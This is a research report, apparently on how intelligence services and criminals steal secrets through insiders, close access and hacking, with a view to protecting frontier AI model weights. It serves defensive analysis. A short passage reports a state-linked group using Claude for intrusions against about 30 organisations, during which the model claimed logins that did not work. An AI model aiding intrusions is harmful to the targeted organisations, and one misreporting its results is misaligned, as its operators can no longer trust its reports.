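Who brought the program into Natanz is much less clear. In September 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Mossad. He got into the plant in 2007 by posing as a mechanic for a front company, after an earlier front company had failed. On several visits he collected details of the plant's equipment, which the programmers used to adjust their code. The account left open whether he plugged in a USB stick himself or infected the computer of an engineer who then carried the program to the controllers.

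In January 2024 Modderkolk named a different man, Erik van Sabben, in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Van Sabben was a Dutch engineer who worked for a transport company in Dubai, had an Iranian wife and did business in Iran. According to the newspaper, the AIVD recruited him in 2005, and in 2007 he brought the malware into Natanz with a water pump. He died in a motorcycle accident in the United Arab Emirates in January 2009. The Dutch services reportedly knew they were helping with sabotage but not that it involved a new cyberweapon, so van Sabben may not have known either.

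In both accounts, the AIVD recruited a man who had a business reason to be at Natanz in 2007. They disagree about his nationality and how the code got in. Modderkolk worked on both, so the second is closer to a correction than to independent confirmation, and both rely on anonymous sources. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who did much of the early work on Stuxnet's purpose, objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of Stuxnet. The pump may have come with a computer, or given van Sabben an excuse to bring one, but nobody has publicly shown either.

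The attackers later did without a recruited carrier, as far as anyone knows. The security company Symantec found that the versions released in 2009 and 2010 first infected five Iranian organisations. The attackers apparently expected employees or contractors to carry the program to Natanz without realising it, and they made these versions copy themselves much more aggressively to improve the chances. The program spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with enrichment, and a security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. A carrier who can reach the right machine is valuable partly because the malware then doesn't have to spread, so fewer people have a chance to notice it.

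In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks and found that all of them used USB drives. Somebody had to carry each drive, but nobody can tell from the malware alone how many of them knew what they were carrying.

### A computer the network already trusts

Most networks have no air gap, but companies usually trust a computer in their own office more than one outside. In October 2018 a federal court in San Diego unsealed an indictment of officers from the Jiangsu bureau of China's Ministry of State Security, where Xu Yanjun worked, and hackers they allegedly directed. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants conspired from January 2010 to May 2015 to steal aviation technology by breaking into companies' computers. Two of the defendants, Tian Xi and Gu Gen, worked for a French aerospace company at its office in Suzhou, in Jiangsu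 province.

Security Affairs, summarising research by the security company CrowdStrike, identifies the French company as Safran and says Xu recruited Tian in November 2013. In January 2014, Tian allegedly used a USB stick to install Sakula, a program that gives hackers remote control of a computer. In February, police warned the company about malware on its systems. Gu, who according to Infosecurity Magazine was head of IT and security in Suzhou, allegedly passed the warning to the intelligence officers. Prosecutors say the conspirators had an internet domain deleted the same day because it linked the malware to one of their accounts.

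Tian's alleged task took little time or skill. Gu's help may have been more useful, because a company can't investigate an intruder discreetly if its local head of security is working for him. Even so, police learned of the malware after only about a month. An insider can get a program past the outer defences, but the program usually has to contact its operators over the internet, where outsiders may spot the traffic.

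The Associated Press reported that none of the defendants was in custody when the indictment became public, and that the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Security Affairs later referred to the arrest of two insiders, but no American court has tried Tian or Gu, so the charges against them remain unproven.

An employee can also hand over a login without installing anything. In November 2025 CrowdStrike said it had dismissed an insider who shared pictures of his screen with outsiders. The hackers told the news site BleepingComputer they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access and had received cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. CrowdStrike said nobody had breached its systems. Outsiders using an employee's login can reach only what the employee is allowed to reach, and the company's records will link the activity to that employee if anyone investigates. A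 login from an unexpected country may also raise an alarm. North Korea's laptop farms, described in Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026), avoid that problem by using American addresses.

### A rental car beside the OPCW

Wi-Fi signals pass through a building's walls, so a hacker can try to log in to the network from the car park. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence interrupted a team from Russia's GRU that had parked at a hotel beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The car's boot, which faced the headquarters, held an antenna, a computer and a battery. At the time, the OPCW was examining the nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. It was also investigating a suspected chemical attack in Douma by the Syrian government, a Russian ally.

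The Dutch authorities said two of the four men were hackers and the other two were there to support them. One of the men had kept a taxi receipt for a ride from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport. The men had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane home instead of prosecuting them. Russia described the trip as routine. American prosecutors charged all four that October, but none has stood trial.

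The officers went home free, but the GRU lost their equipment and their identities became known. An intelligence service that expects its operative to be caught has good reason to send someone expendable.

### The case against Igor D'iu

American prosecutors believe Russia did this in California in 2026. On 18 November they announced the indictment of Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, on charges of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiracy, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) alleges that people he met on Telegram recruited him before he entered the United States illegally that summer. The recruiters allegedly wanted information about employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company that was helping Ukraine.

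D'iu's alleged instructions combined physical surveillance with preparation for hacking. *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller, 2026) reports that his contacts allegedly told him to visit a coffee shop near the company's Palo Alto office, identify the company's employees and photograph their laptops. They also allegedly told him to place his own laptop at chosen spots near the company, so that they could use it remotely to reach networks and employees' information. On this account, D'iu only had to buy a computer and put it where he was told, which required no hacking skills.

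D'iu attracted attention by following people. On 3 September an employee driving from the office towards San Francisco noticed a car that followed her for nearly 30 miles, allegedly running a red light. She called the police and drove to a police station. After officers contacted D'iu, he allegedly changed cars, got a new phone number and went to Nevada, then came back and continued. The FBI arrested him on 30 October. The Associated Press' *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026) reports that agents found at his home $18,000 in cash, wireless networking equipment and a notebook with employees' addresses and career histories.

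The published evidence about who directed D'iu is weaker than officials' statements suggest. A senior FBI official said that the Russian government had allegedly recruited, directed and funded him. But the Associated Press found it unclear who had given him his tasks, although his contacts told him he was working for "the Motherland". In the affidavit supporting the arrest, FBI agent Winston Wong relies partly on the argument that Russian intelligence often uses criminals and other disposable agents. One of his examples is a Mexican citizen who went to Miami in 2020 to note the number plate and parking place of a particular car for someone he believed was a Russian official. Wong says he included only what he needed to justify an arrest, so the FBI may have stronger evidence.

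D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November and remained in custody, with his next hearing due on 17 December, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. He faces up to 21 years in prison if a jury convicts him on every count. RIA Novosti cites a Bloomberg report that the company was Palantir, which makes software for the American military and intelligence agencies, and that no confidential information leaked. If that is right, the operation may have produced little beyond a notebook of names and addresses.

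### Su Bin's choice of files

Hackers who get into a large company may find millions of files with names that mean nothing to them. Copying everything takes time and creates a lot of suspicious traffic, while copying at random may miss the design they need. Someone who knows the subject can help them choose which files to copy.

Su Bin, whom the US Department of Justice describes as a China-based businessman in aviation and aerospace, worked with two hackers in China. He emailed them the names of people and companies to target. Once they were inside a network, they sent him lists of its files and folders, and he marked the ones to take. He also translated stolen documents from English and helped write reports on their value. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to break into American defence contractors' networks and send stolen military data to China, and received 46 months in prison.

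Their main success was obtaining files on the C-17, a large military transport aircraft made by Boeing. In a report that investigators found, the hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 of these files, totaling about 65 gigabytes. They had reason to exaggerate because their readers might reward them, but Su's guilty plea and the emails leave little doubt about how he and the hackers divided the work.

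Su didn't work at Boeing and didn't have to enter its offices. Knowledge is therefore the one contribution that doesn't require being on site, provided an outside specialist can understand the file names. Xu wanted a similar list when he asked the GE engineer David Zheng for a directory of the files on his work laptop. An employee could guide the hackers better than Su, because he would know which of five similar designs the company had adopted. He could also point them to a colleague's misleadingly named folder.

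### The building across the street

In 2022 the security company Volexity investigated an intrusion at an organisation in Washington and found that hackers had used its Wi-Fi from thousands of miles away. The company published the case in November 2024 and called the method a "Nearest Neighbor Attack".

According to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024), the hackers tried common passwords on many accounts until they had valid logins for three employees. The organisation's internet services also required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so the passwords were not enough to get in. Its office Wi-Fi required only a password, but the hackers were across an ocean and out of range.

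They solved this by breaking into organisations in nearby buildings and looking for a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled the computer through its wired connection and used its adapter to join the target's Wi-Fi. One neighbour was easier to break into because its remote-access system didn't require a second login check. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*, the hackers also compromised a third organisation, from which they could reach both the target and the first neighbour by Wi-Fi.

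Volexity thought it had shut the hackers out, but about a month later they returned through the organisation's guest Wi-Fi. One machine could be reached from both the guest network and the internal one, which the organisation had believed were completely separate, and the hackers still had a login that nobody had reset.

Volexity attributes the intrusion with high confidence to the Russian group often called Fancy Bear, or APT28, based on a hacking tool that Microsoft says only this group uses. American prosecutors have tied the group to GRU Unit 26165 and say the two hackers caught in The Hague belonged to the same unit. TechSpot calls the new technique an evolution of the GRU's earlier close-access work. Getting caught in The Hague would have been a good reason to develop it, although Volexity's evidence doesn't establish a motive. The group may also have used the method more than once.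 MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024. The end date is the month in which Volexity published, however, so it is weak evidence that the activity lasted that long.

Volexity considers the method effectively a close-access operation without the risk of arrest. The description is fair because the attackers still needed a device near the target. Instead of the antenna in the rental car, they used the neighbour's computer, which its owner had already set up and left running.

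### Whether strong defences force attackers to use people

People who work in security often argue that as networks get harder to hack, spies have to go back to recruiting employees and entering buildings. The GRU's alleged operations against anti-doping officials fit this argument, because the officers travelled only when remote hacking had not been enough. The Natanz operation also fits, at least for the first delivery of the malware.

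In Washington, strong defences had a different effect. The second check on internet logins forced the hackers to change their plan, but they switched to a different network instead of using a person. TechTarget reports that the attack succeeded only because the Wi-Fi lacked the same check. We can't tell from this case whether the GRU would otherwise have sent a team, tried to recruit an employee, looked for a software flaw or given up.

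The French case weakens the argument in another way, because Tian's recruitment doesn't show that Safran's network was especially hard to enter. The same Chinese officers allegedly directed remote attacks on other companies, including phishing, and planted malware on the website of Capstone Turbine in Los Angeles to infect its visitors. If the charges are true, they knew how to hack an aerospace company remotely. They may have used Tian because Safran had an office in their own province, where meeting an employee carried almost no risk.

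Services therefore seem to compare the money, effort and risk that each method involves. Better security makes hacking harder, but whether using a person is the better choice depends on where the person is and what happens if someone catches him. A source in Suzhou was cheap and safe for a Chinese service, while sending a team to The Hague did the GRU serious damage. A recruit found on Telegram may be cheap anywhere, although D'iu's alleged driving suggests that such recruits may do poor work.

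A complete air gap comes closest to forcing attackers to use a person on site, but that person may not know he is helping. In 2024 ESET described how the group GoldenJackal infected internet-connected computers at a European government organisation and waited for staff to plug in USB drives. The malware travelled on the drives to isolated computers, collected files and carried them back the same way. The hackers didn't have to recruit anyone, but they had to wait for staff to move the drives and couldn't choose the day or the machine, as they could have with a willing insider.

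### What stronger AI hacking tools change

AI tools make remote hacking cheaper and faster. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, collecting logins and sorting stolen data by intelligence value. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have logins that didn't work. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so an intelligence service in late 2026 can attempt many more intrusions with the same staff.

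AI agents are most likely to replace the person in the car park. The nearest-neighbour method requires hackers to break into several nearby organisations they don't care about, which is tedious work that an agent can do. Suppose ten organisations are within Wi-Fi range of a target, and hackers have a 5% chance of finding a usable computer in each. If the chances are independent, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If better tools raise the chance for each organisation to 20%, the overall chance becomes 89%. But a data centre surrounded by empty land has no neighbours to hack, so someone would still have to bring a device within range.

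AI could also take over the work Su Bin did. A model can read a list of a million file names, translate documents and suggest which ones deserve attention, without needing a background in aviation. But it can't supply information that nobody wrote down. An insider can still tell the hackers things they couldn't find by searching, such as that a project has been abandoned or that the real results are in a private notebook.

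AI has mixed effects on how much attackers need an insider's login. It helps them write convincing phishing messages and find software flaws that let them in without a login. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair those flaws first, and a company that builds frontier models can use its newest ones before outsiders can. If the company closes most of the remote routes into its network, an employee with legitimate access becomes more valuable to an attacker. At a supplier or small research group without such tools, hacking will probably remain easier than recruiting an insider.

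AI changes the air gap least, because even the most skilled hacker can't send data over a connection that doesn't exist. But AI may make a single delivery of malware more useful. Stuxnet's programmers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz in advance, since they couldn't send the code instructions once it was inside. A program that could analyze an unfamiliar network and act without instructions would need less preparation, and the person carrying it in might not have to make several visits first.

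For now, malware that relies on an AI model is hard to use behind an air gap. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team described in July 2025 and linked with moderate confidence to Fancy Bear, got its commands by sending questions to an AI model over the internet. On an isolated network, such malware would have to bring a model with it, which would make it much larger and easier to notice, or find one already there. Most isolated networks have neither a capable model nor the chips to run it, but one at a frontier AI company may well have both.

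## Which of these methods only a state can use

People who work in security often treat a bribed employee or a hidden microphone as evidence that a state is involved. RAND's scale of attackers seems to support this view, since only the teams at OC4 and OC5 include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. If the view is right, a company worried only about criminals can concentrate on securing its network, and a company that catches a paid insider can assume a government paid them. RAND has twice asked experts which attackers can use which methods, and the answers seem to contradict each other.

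### The scores from 2024

For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and only two specialised in insider threats. The experts rated 38 methods of stealing weights, or of getting closer to them, from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. The researchers then showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Each published score is therefore the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred rather than a calculated average.

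A score represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80% and a 5 means more than 80%. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
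| Bribery and persuasion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leaving doctored USB devices for staff to find | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Access to devices elsewhere, such as hotels | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Emanations and similar leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

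The scores for bribery and extortion jump from 1 for a lone hacker (OC2) to 4 for a crime syndicate (OC3), then stay at 4 for an ordinary state operation. A syndicate therefore does about as well with these two methods as a state that isn't making a special effort. Placement fits the common belief that only states can use these methods much better, because criminals can't use it and it gets easier with each step up the scale. Exploiting emanations is difficult even for the best-funded states.

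The OC3 level includes both syndicates and insiders, and each score in its column reflects whichever of them would do best. The 3 for direct access to machines may therefore describe a technician with a badge better than a hacking syndicate. The 2 for eavesdropping looks low for an insider if the former OpenAI engineer made the recordings that prosecutors allege. The engineer has not been tried.

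RAND counts eight methods that are probably infeasible up to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. The published scores show nine, or eight if you leave out military seizure of a building, which scores above 1 only at OC5. Seven of the nine involve people or physical presence: placement, financial or legal pressure on a whole company, emanations, defeating electronic locks and cameras, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-ins and military seizure. The other two are planting secret weaknesses in security products and reconstructing a model from its answers.

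Most of the methods that seem to be available only to states are human or physical. But eight of the 15 methods in RAND's categories for people, physical access and hard-to-reach networks score 2 or more at OC3. A company that discovers one of these methods in use can therefore tell little about the attacker without considering which method it is.

"Infeasible" is also too strong for a score of 1. If ten criminal groups each had a 10% chance of success and acted independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. When scoring, the experts also had to consider whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk, so a gang might score 1 for an armed break-in that it could carry out but would rather avoid. RAND's example is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, where the intruders incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth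 break-in there in two years.

### Why the 2026 ratings look so different

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level, including OC1. In 2024, bribery, extortion and placement all scored 1 at that level.

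The newer study rates human threats highly partly because it is about algorithmic insights, which even an amateur might overhear at a conference. It also added elicitation and former employees to the list of methods. Its examples of what even the weakest attackers can exploit include former employees, social engineering and exposed passwords, but not bribery, extortion or placement. The high ratings may therefore reflect careless talk more than recruitment.

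The two scales also seem to measure different things. According to their methods chapter, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts whether each method was feasible, yes or no, then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If the scores reflect the share of yes answers, a high score can mean that experts agree a method is feasible, even if they don't think it is likely to work. For example, if all 20 experts gave a method a 50% chance of working and considered that feasible, it would score 5 on this scale but 3 on the 2024 scale.

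Readers can't settle the matter by comparing individual scores. The 2026 study says its full results are in Appendix D, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, and the study's list of tables includes no table of scores. The 2024 scores are the better guide to bribery, extortion and placement because they are public and their meaning is defined. The 2026 study is more useful on leaks that require no recruitment.

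Neither study's findings about states deserve much confidence. In 2024 the experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on human intelligence, physical access, emanations, OC4 and OC5. The scores needed to distinguish states from criminals are therefore the least reliable.

In 2026 the experts disagreed about defences partly because of their backgrounds. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. The former intelligence staff may know of operations that never became public, or they may overestimate the methods they were trained to use. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

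### What criminals have offered employees

Bribery doesn't require a state, and criminal cases are better evidence of this than expert opinion. In the summer of 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, flew to the United States to recruit a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's factory in Nevada. He offered $500,000, then $1 million, which is the entire budget RAND allows for an OC3 operation. The employee was to put malware on Tesla's network while Kriuchkov's associates distracted the security team with a flood of internet traffic. They would then steal data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid.

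The employee told Tesla, which contacted the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles that August. He pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced to the ten months he had already served. Prosecutors did not allege that the Russian government was involved. Kriuchkov had said that his group had done the same thing at other companies, but he had an obvious reason to say so to a nervous recruit.

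Bribes can be much smaller when the staff are poorly paid. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer support workers to copy the personal details of about 69,000 customers, so that they could impersonate Coinbase and trick the customers into handing over money. The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay. Coinbase estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million. A customers' lawsuit alleges that one worker at a contractor in India photographed records and sold the pictures for $200 each, which would be within the $1,000 budget of an amateur in RAND's OC1 category.

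RAND's low score for bribery by amateurs may still be right, because a support worker's photographs wouldn't help anyone get a model's weights. The price of a bribe depends on what the employee can access and what they stand to lose. A well-paid AI researcher would presumably cost far more to bribe than a call-centre worker, though a contractor with access to the same documents as the researcher might not.

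Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, the group that said it had agreed to pay a CrowdStrike insider $25,000 in 2025, is also criminal. It told BleepingComputer that it had tried to buy CrowdStrike's reports on hacking groups connected with it, but had not received them. It said CrowdStrike had already found the insider and cut off his access by the time the group got his login cookies. Intelligence services also typically want to read investigators' files on them, so even the choice of target may not distinguish a state from a gang.

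Criminals can also combine human sources with implants and keep an operation going for years. From 2012 to 2017, Muhammad Fahd bribed staff at an AT&T call centre near Seattle to unlock phones from the company's network. When AT&T introduced a new system, he paid them to install malware and unauthorised network equipment. One employee received $428,500. An American court sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021.

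Close access can be even cheaper. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, said that hobbyists leave USB sticks in company car parks for curious employees to plug in. He also described a $180 charging cable that hides a device an attacker can control wirelessly, though he had not seen any report of its use in a real attack.

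Nevo argued that no chief executive has 50 employees they can be 98% sure would never steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, the chance that at least one would steal them is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50), if their decisions are independent.

An outsider still has to find that person. If he approaches ten of the 50 at random, he has only an 18% chance of meeting anyone willing. If half of those who refuse report him, the company is almost certain to hear about it. Being reported matters less to someone writing from abroad under a false name, whether he works for a gang or a government, than to someone who turns up in person, as Kriuchkov did.

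### What is left to states

States mostly use the same methods as criminals, apart from long-term placement and a few technical methods. The main advantage states have is that they can use the shared methods for longer and with less fear of punishment.

A state can make its officers' work legal at home and difficult to punish abroad. The four GRU officers whom the Dutch caught in 2018 had diplomatic passports and flew home, while Kriuchkov spent months in an American jail. A state can also pass laws that force others to help. Nevo, quoted by Rodriguez and Harris, says Chinese rules require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its hackers. A gang has to find such flaws itself or buy them. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker in its scores, and warns that companies would find it much harder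 to protect weights in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against them.

Border officials can demand access to devices that a thief would have to steal. RAND cites the case of Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American border officers detained him on his return from Chile and pressed him into letting them search his work phone. The search had no known link to espionage, but an intelligence service could use the same power. States can also order telephone and internet companies to give them access to customers' communications. Criminals can bribe a phone company's staff, as Fahd did, but they lose that access when the company catches the employee.

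Criminals can also threaten an employee's relatives, and RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. But a state can take away a passport, impose an exit ban or imprison a parent, and can keep up the pressure for years. Relatives threatened by their own government may also be unable to turn to the police, as they could if a gang threatened them, because the police may be the ones making the threat.

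Only the slowest kind of placement, training a student and waiting for them to reach a frontier company, points strongly to a state. Criminals can also be patient, as Fahd was when he kept his scheme going for five years, but that scheme made money throughout. A gang that trained a student would spend money for years with no income and no certainty that the secrets would still be worth selling. A rival company could place someone much faster, because it already employs people with the right skills.

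States can also exchange prisoners. China recovered Xu Yanjun after he had served about six and a half years of a 20-year sentence, and Russia recovered the ten illegals within two weeks of their arrest in 2010. In August 2024 Russia also got back a criminal hacker, Roman Seleznev, whom an American court had sentenced to 27 years for stealing payment card data. A gang couldn't have made that trade because it has no prisoners to offer in return. An officer who travels to meet a source can reasonably hope that his government will try to bring him home, but the source has less reason to hope for this, especially if he is a citizen of the country that imprisons him.

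## What court cases and declassified files can prove

Experts' estimates of which methods work matter more because nobody can count real operations. Calculating a success rate requires the number of successful operations and the number attempted. Public evidence provides neither, because it covers only operations that somebody discovered and that later became public. These cases differ systematically from those missing from the public record, which creates a selection problem.

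### How an operation becomes public

An operation ends in a trial only if someone notices it, investigators identify a suspect they can reach, and prosecutors are willing to discuss the evidence in open court. A company may instead dismiss a thief quietly to avoid embarrassment. Prosecutors may accept a plea to a lesser charge to keep counterintelligence methods secret, so a spy can appear in court records as someone who stored documents improperly. Court records also overrepresent operations that leave usable evidence, since an engineer who emails files abroad is easier to convict than one who explains a training method over dinner.

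Declassified files avoid some of these problems, but they are old and the government that owns them chooses what to release. The NSA kept its history of TEMPEST secret for 35 years. Leaks can be more recent, but they usually expose only one side's operations. Edward Snowden's documents are good evidence that the NSA altered equipment on its way to buyers, but they don't show whether Chinese or Russian services did it more often.

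### The Pentagon's file on 209 Americans

The most detailed public statistics on people who spied come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. The department founded it in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. Herbig's 2017 study covers 209 people from the centre's database, up from 117 in the first report in 1992.

Besides people who were convicted, the database includes people who defected, died or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them. It also includes people who leaked secrets to the press, such as Snowden. But it covers only American citizens, so it excludes foreign intelligence officers such as Xu Yanjun. Most of the people in it passed national security information to a foreign government, so it is a better guide to spying on the Pentagon than on a technology company.

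| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteers | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruits | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money as sole or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause as sole or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

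Across all three periods, 120 people volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. Volunteers are probably easier to catch, since many first make contact at an embassy that the FBI watches. Companies therefore can't conclude from these counts alone that they should worry more about volunteers than about case officers. If volunteers were twice as likely to be caught as recruits, the same counts would mean that about 59% of all spies were recruits.

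The fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, is also less reassuring than it looks because the data end in 2015. Someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then. Investigators had at least 36 years to find everyone in the earliest group, but some long careers that began after 1990 may not have come to light yet.

PERSEREC's staff judged spies' motives from published accounts, not interviews, and sometimes had only the spy's own explanation after arrest. Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective, and attributes part of the recent rise in divided loyalties to a wider definition of espionage. The figures are reasonable evidence that money is a common motive among Americans caught spying, but they can't show how common it is among those who aren't caught.

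### The CSIS list of Chinese espionage

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and early 2023. The list leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and spying on other countries or on American firms in China. Where CSIS could identify the culprit and the purpose, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees, 41% involved private Chinese citizens, and 10% involved others, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Some 46% of incidents involved hacking.

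The 224 entries do not each represent one operation. One entry covers a single engineer, and another covers hackers accused of breaking into more than 100 organisations. Some events appear twice. The entries for April 2005 and April 2006 use identical words to describe what seems to be the same theft from NASA. A former Broadcom engineer has one entry for when prosecutors charged him and another for when a court sentenced him.

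The list also mixes proven cases with accusations. It states as fact that Chinese officials put spyware on Carlos Gutierrez's laptop in Beijing, though nobody has publicly established this. Its first entry says that three men set up a joint venture to steal trade secrets from Lucent, a telecommunications company. *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) reports that one of them jumped bail and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two.

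Some entries don't describe spying, such as one about an Arkansas professor who pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his Chinese patents. Rowe, a legal scholar who examined prosecutions of American academics, found that none of the professors labelled as spies had been charged with economic espionage. The total also depends heavily on how researchers define espionage. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) included people who broke arms-export rules, many of whom CSIS would exclude.

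CSIS calls hacking China's preferred method, while Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the most damaging one. Both could be right, since one claim is about frequency and the other about harm, but public cases can't settle either. A security company can report a hack without naming anyone, whereas a human source usually becomes public only after an arrest, so public cases probably overstate how common hacking is relative to human intelligence. The total harm from each method can't be calculated either, because some thefts are never discovered.

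### The same convictions, very different numbers of operations

Suppose courts convict 20 people for 20 separate operations over a decade, and half of all detected operations end in a conviction. Investigators must then have detected 40 operations. The total number depends on the chance of detection, which nobody knows:

| Chance of detection | Detected | Total operations | Never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
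| 80% | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| 4% | 40 | 1,000 | 960 |

Court records would look the same in all three cases. The totals depend just as much on the share of detected operations that reach a courtroom. If that share were a tenth instead of half, every total would be five times larger.

National security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had stayed secret, which illustrates this second gap. Someone had detected those attacks, since the experts knew about them, so any undetected attacks would add to the total. If their account is right, an estimate based on public cases will be far too low for the most capable attackers. But they were talking about state attacks in general, so we can't tell from their account how many involved human sources or close access.

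Even a reliable total would not give a success rate, because some undetected operations fail when the recruit loses interest or finds nothing useful, and others succeed before they are detected. Of the Americans in PERSEREC's most recent group, 72% had passed information before anyone stopped them.

Longer operations are also more likely to be detected. If a source has a 10% chance of being caught each year, someone who spies for one year has a 90% chance of avoiding detection. Someone who spies for 16 years, as Ana Montes did for Cuba, has only about a 19% chance. Court records therefore probably overrepresent long relationships compared with people who copied one set of files and stopped.

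Trends are just as ambiguous, because a rise in convictions could come from more spying or more investigation. CSIS found that 69% of the incidents it lists came to light after Xi Jinping took office, but acknowledges that growth in the list since 2009 could reflect more reporting rather than more spying.

### Accusations that collapsed

Public cases can also make the threat look larger than it is. In October 2014 the FBI arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service in Ohio. Prosecutors accused her of taking restricted data about American dams and of lying about a meeting with a Chinese official, a former classmate. They dropped every charge in March 2015, a week before her trial. The Commerce Department fired her anyway, and in 2022 agreed to settle with her for about $1.8 million.

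Two months after Chen's case ended, the FBI arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of wire fraud, alleging that he had shared the design of an American laboratory device with colleagues in China. Other scientists, including one of the device's inventors, explained that his emails concerned something different. Prosecutors dropped the case that September. They had misunderstood the physics, and prosecutors could make a similar mistake in any case about advanced technology, including AI.

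*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) is one of two studies that have tried to measure how often such cases fail. It examined 276 people charged under the American law on trade secret theft and economic espionage between 1996 and 2020. Kim worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, and inferred defendants' ethnicity from their names. Among defendants with Asian names whose cases had finished, 26% were acquitted, had all charges dropped or were guilty only of offences such as lying to investigators, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Kim calls these defendants "possibly innocent" but warns that such outcomes do not prove innocence, since a case can also collapse because a judge excludes key evidence.

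Fang and Li used a larger sample of 419 defendants, including companies, and found a similar gap. Among defendants whose cases had closed, 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30%) were acquitted or had their cases dismissed, compared with 39 of the 215 others (18%). The economists reasoned that prosecutors who apply the same standard to everyone should lose about equally often against each group. If they lose more often against one group, they may be charging its members on weaker evidence.

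This conclusion depends on assumptions about how prosecutors and potential thieves behave, as Fang and Li acknowledge. Cases involving China may be harder to win because witnesses and documents are abroad. Defendants who fled also complicate the comparison, because 24 of the 33 had Chinese names. If courts would have convicted all 33, the failure rates would be 24% and 17%, and the gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to seven. But some innocent people also flee, especially if they expect unfair treatment. The studies are good evidence that a disparity exists, but they are less reliable on what causes it.

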